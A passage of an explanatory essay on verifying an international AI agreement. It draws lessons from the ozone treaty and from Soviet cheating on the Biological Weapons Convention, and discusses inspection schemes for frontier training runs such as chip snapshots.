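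CFCs were an easier problem than AI. The American government estimated in 1988 that the required cuts would cost the United States $21 billion and yield about $1.4 trillion in long-run benefits, even if no other country made cuts, so the United States did not face a prisoner's dilemma. Companies such as DuPont could also sell substitutes for CFCs, whereas an AI developer has no substitute to sell during a pause.

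The treaty's trade restrictions differ from American chip controls in that a country could escape them by joining. An AI agreement could work similarly if its members sold advanced chips only to countries that accepted inspections and limits on training. It could also give poorer members computing power and access to AI models for medicine and education, much as the ozone fund paid for new factories.

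This would work best on countries that need to import chips and have no hope of leading the race. It would be much weaker against China, which is building its own chips, and useless against the United States if it stayed out. A country that the United States excluded might turn to China, which announced AI partnerships with 28 nations in July 2026, according to Asia Times. The United States and China would have to agree first, and could then use trade to bring in other countries.

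### A treaty that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention shows the risk of agreements between great powers that rely on trust. Its members promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but the treaty, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, provided for no inspections. A country that suspected another could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

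The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear ones. The Soviet Union helped draft the convention, signed it, and then greatly expanded its own programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. By the 1980s the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

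In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it, and many outside scientists accepted the Soviet explanation for years. Western governments learned the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, about two decades after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

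Former Soviet scientists have said they believed the Americans were cheating too. If Soviet leaders also believed this, the lack of inspections did harm both by hiding Soviet cheating from the Americans and by preventing the Americans from proving that they had stopped.

Members later tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of its drug companies and its defences against biological attack. AI companies could raise the same objections to inspectors from a rival country.

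### What inspectors could verify

Frontier training is easier to find than a biological weapons laboratory because of its size. Such a laboratory can look like a vaccine factory, and a small one is easy to hide. A data centre with 100,000 H100s needs roughly 140 megawatts of power, as much as a small city, and satellite images can show its buildings and cooling equipment. Inspectors would find it much harder to tell what the chips are computing.

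In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to detect hidden training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. Inspectors would visit a sample of chips and ask the developer for a record of the training run that produced those snapshots. They would then repeat small parts of the run to see whether the results matched. A developer that had hidden a large run would have snapshots it couldn't explain. But the inspectors would need to know where nearly all the advanced chips were, and no two countries have tried the scheme.

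| What an agreement might limit | What inspectors could check | How a country might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Number of advanced chips | Factory records, serial numbers, visits to data centres | Smuggle chips or make them in secret |
| Size of training runs | Power use, snapshots and training records | Spread the work over many small sites |
| Use of AI to build better AI | Staff and computer logs, through embedded evaluators | Move the work to a secret laboratory |
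| Military use without human approval | Very little, unless the armed forces open their systems | Change the software after the inspection |

Bessent reported agreement on the subject in the last row. A promise to keep humans in charge of weapons may suit both countries anyway, since neither wants software to start a war by accident. But neither could easily tell whether the other was keeping the promise.

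Inspectors also have to detect violations quickly. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese authorities acted, and emissions fell. The ozone treaty survived the six-year delay because a few illegal factories could do only limited damage in that time. When the American lead in AI is about seven months, a country that trained in secret for a year could come out ahead. The same danger appears in Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden progress.

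An agreement would therefore have to start with chips and large data centres, which inspectors can count, and allow for the ones they miss. Each government would also need the power to make its own companies comply. The American government still lacks that power, so even if Trump and Xi agreed to limit training, Congress would probably have to act before the United States could carry out the agreement.
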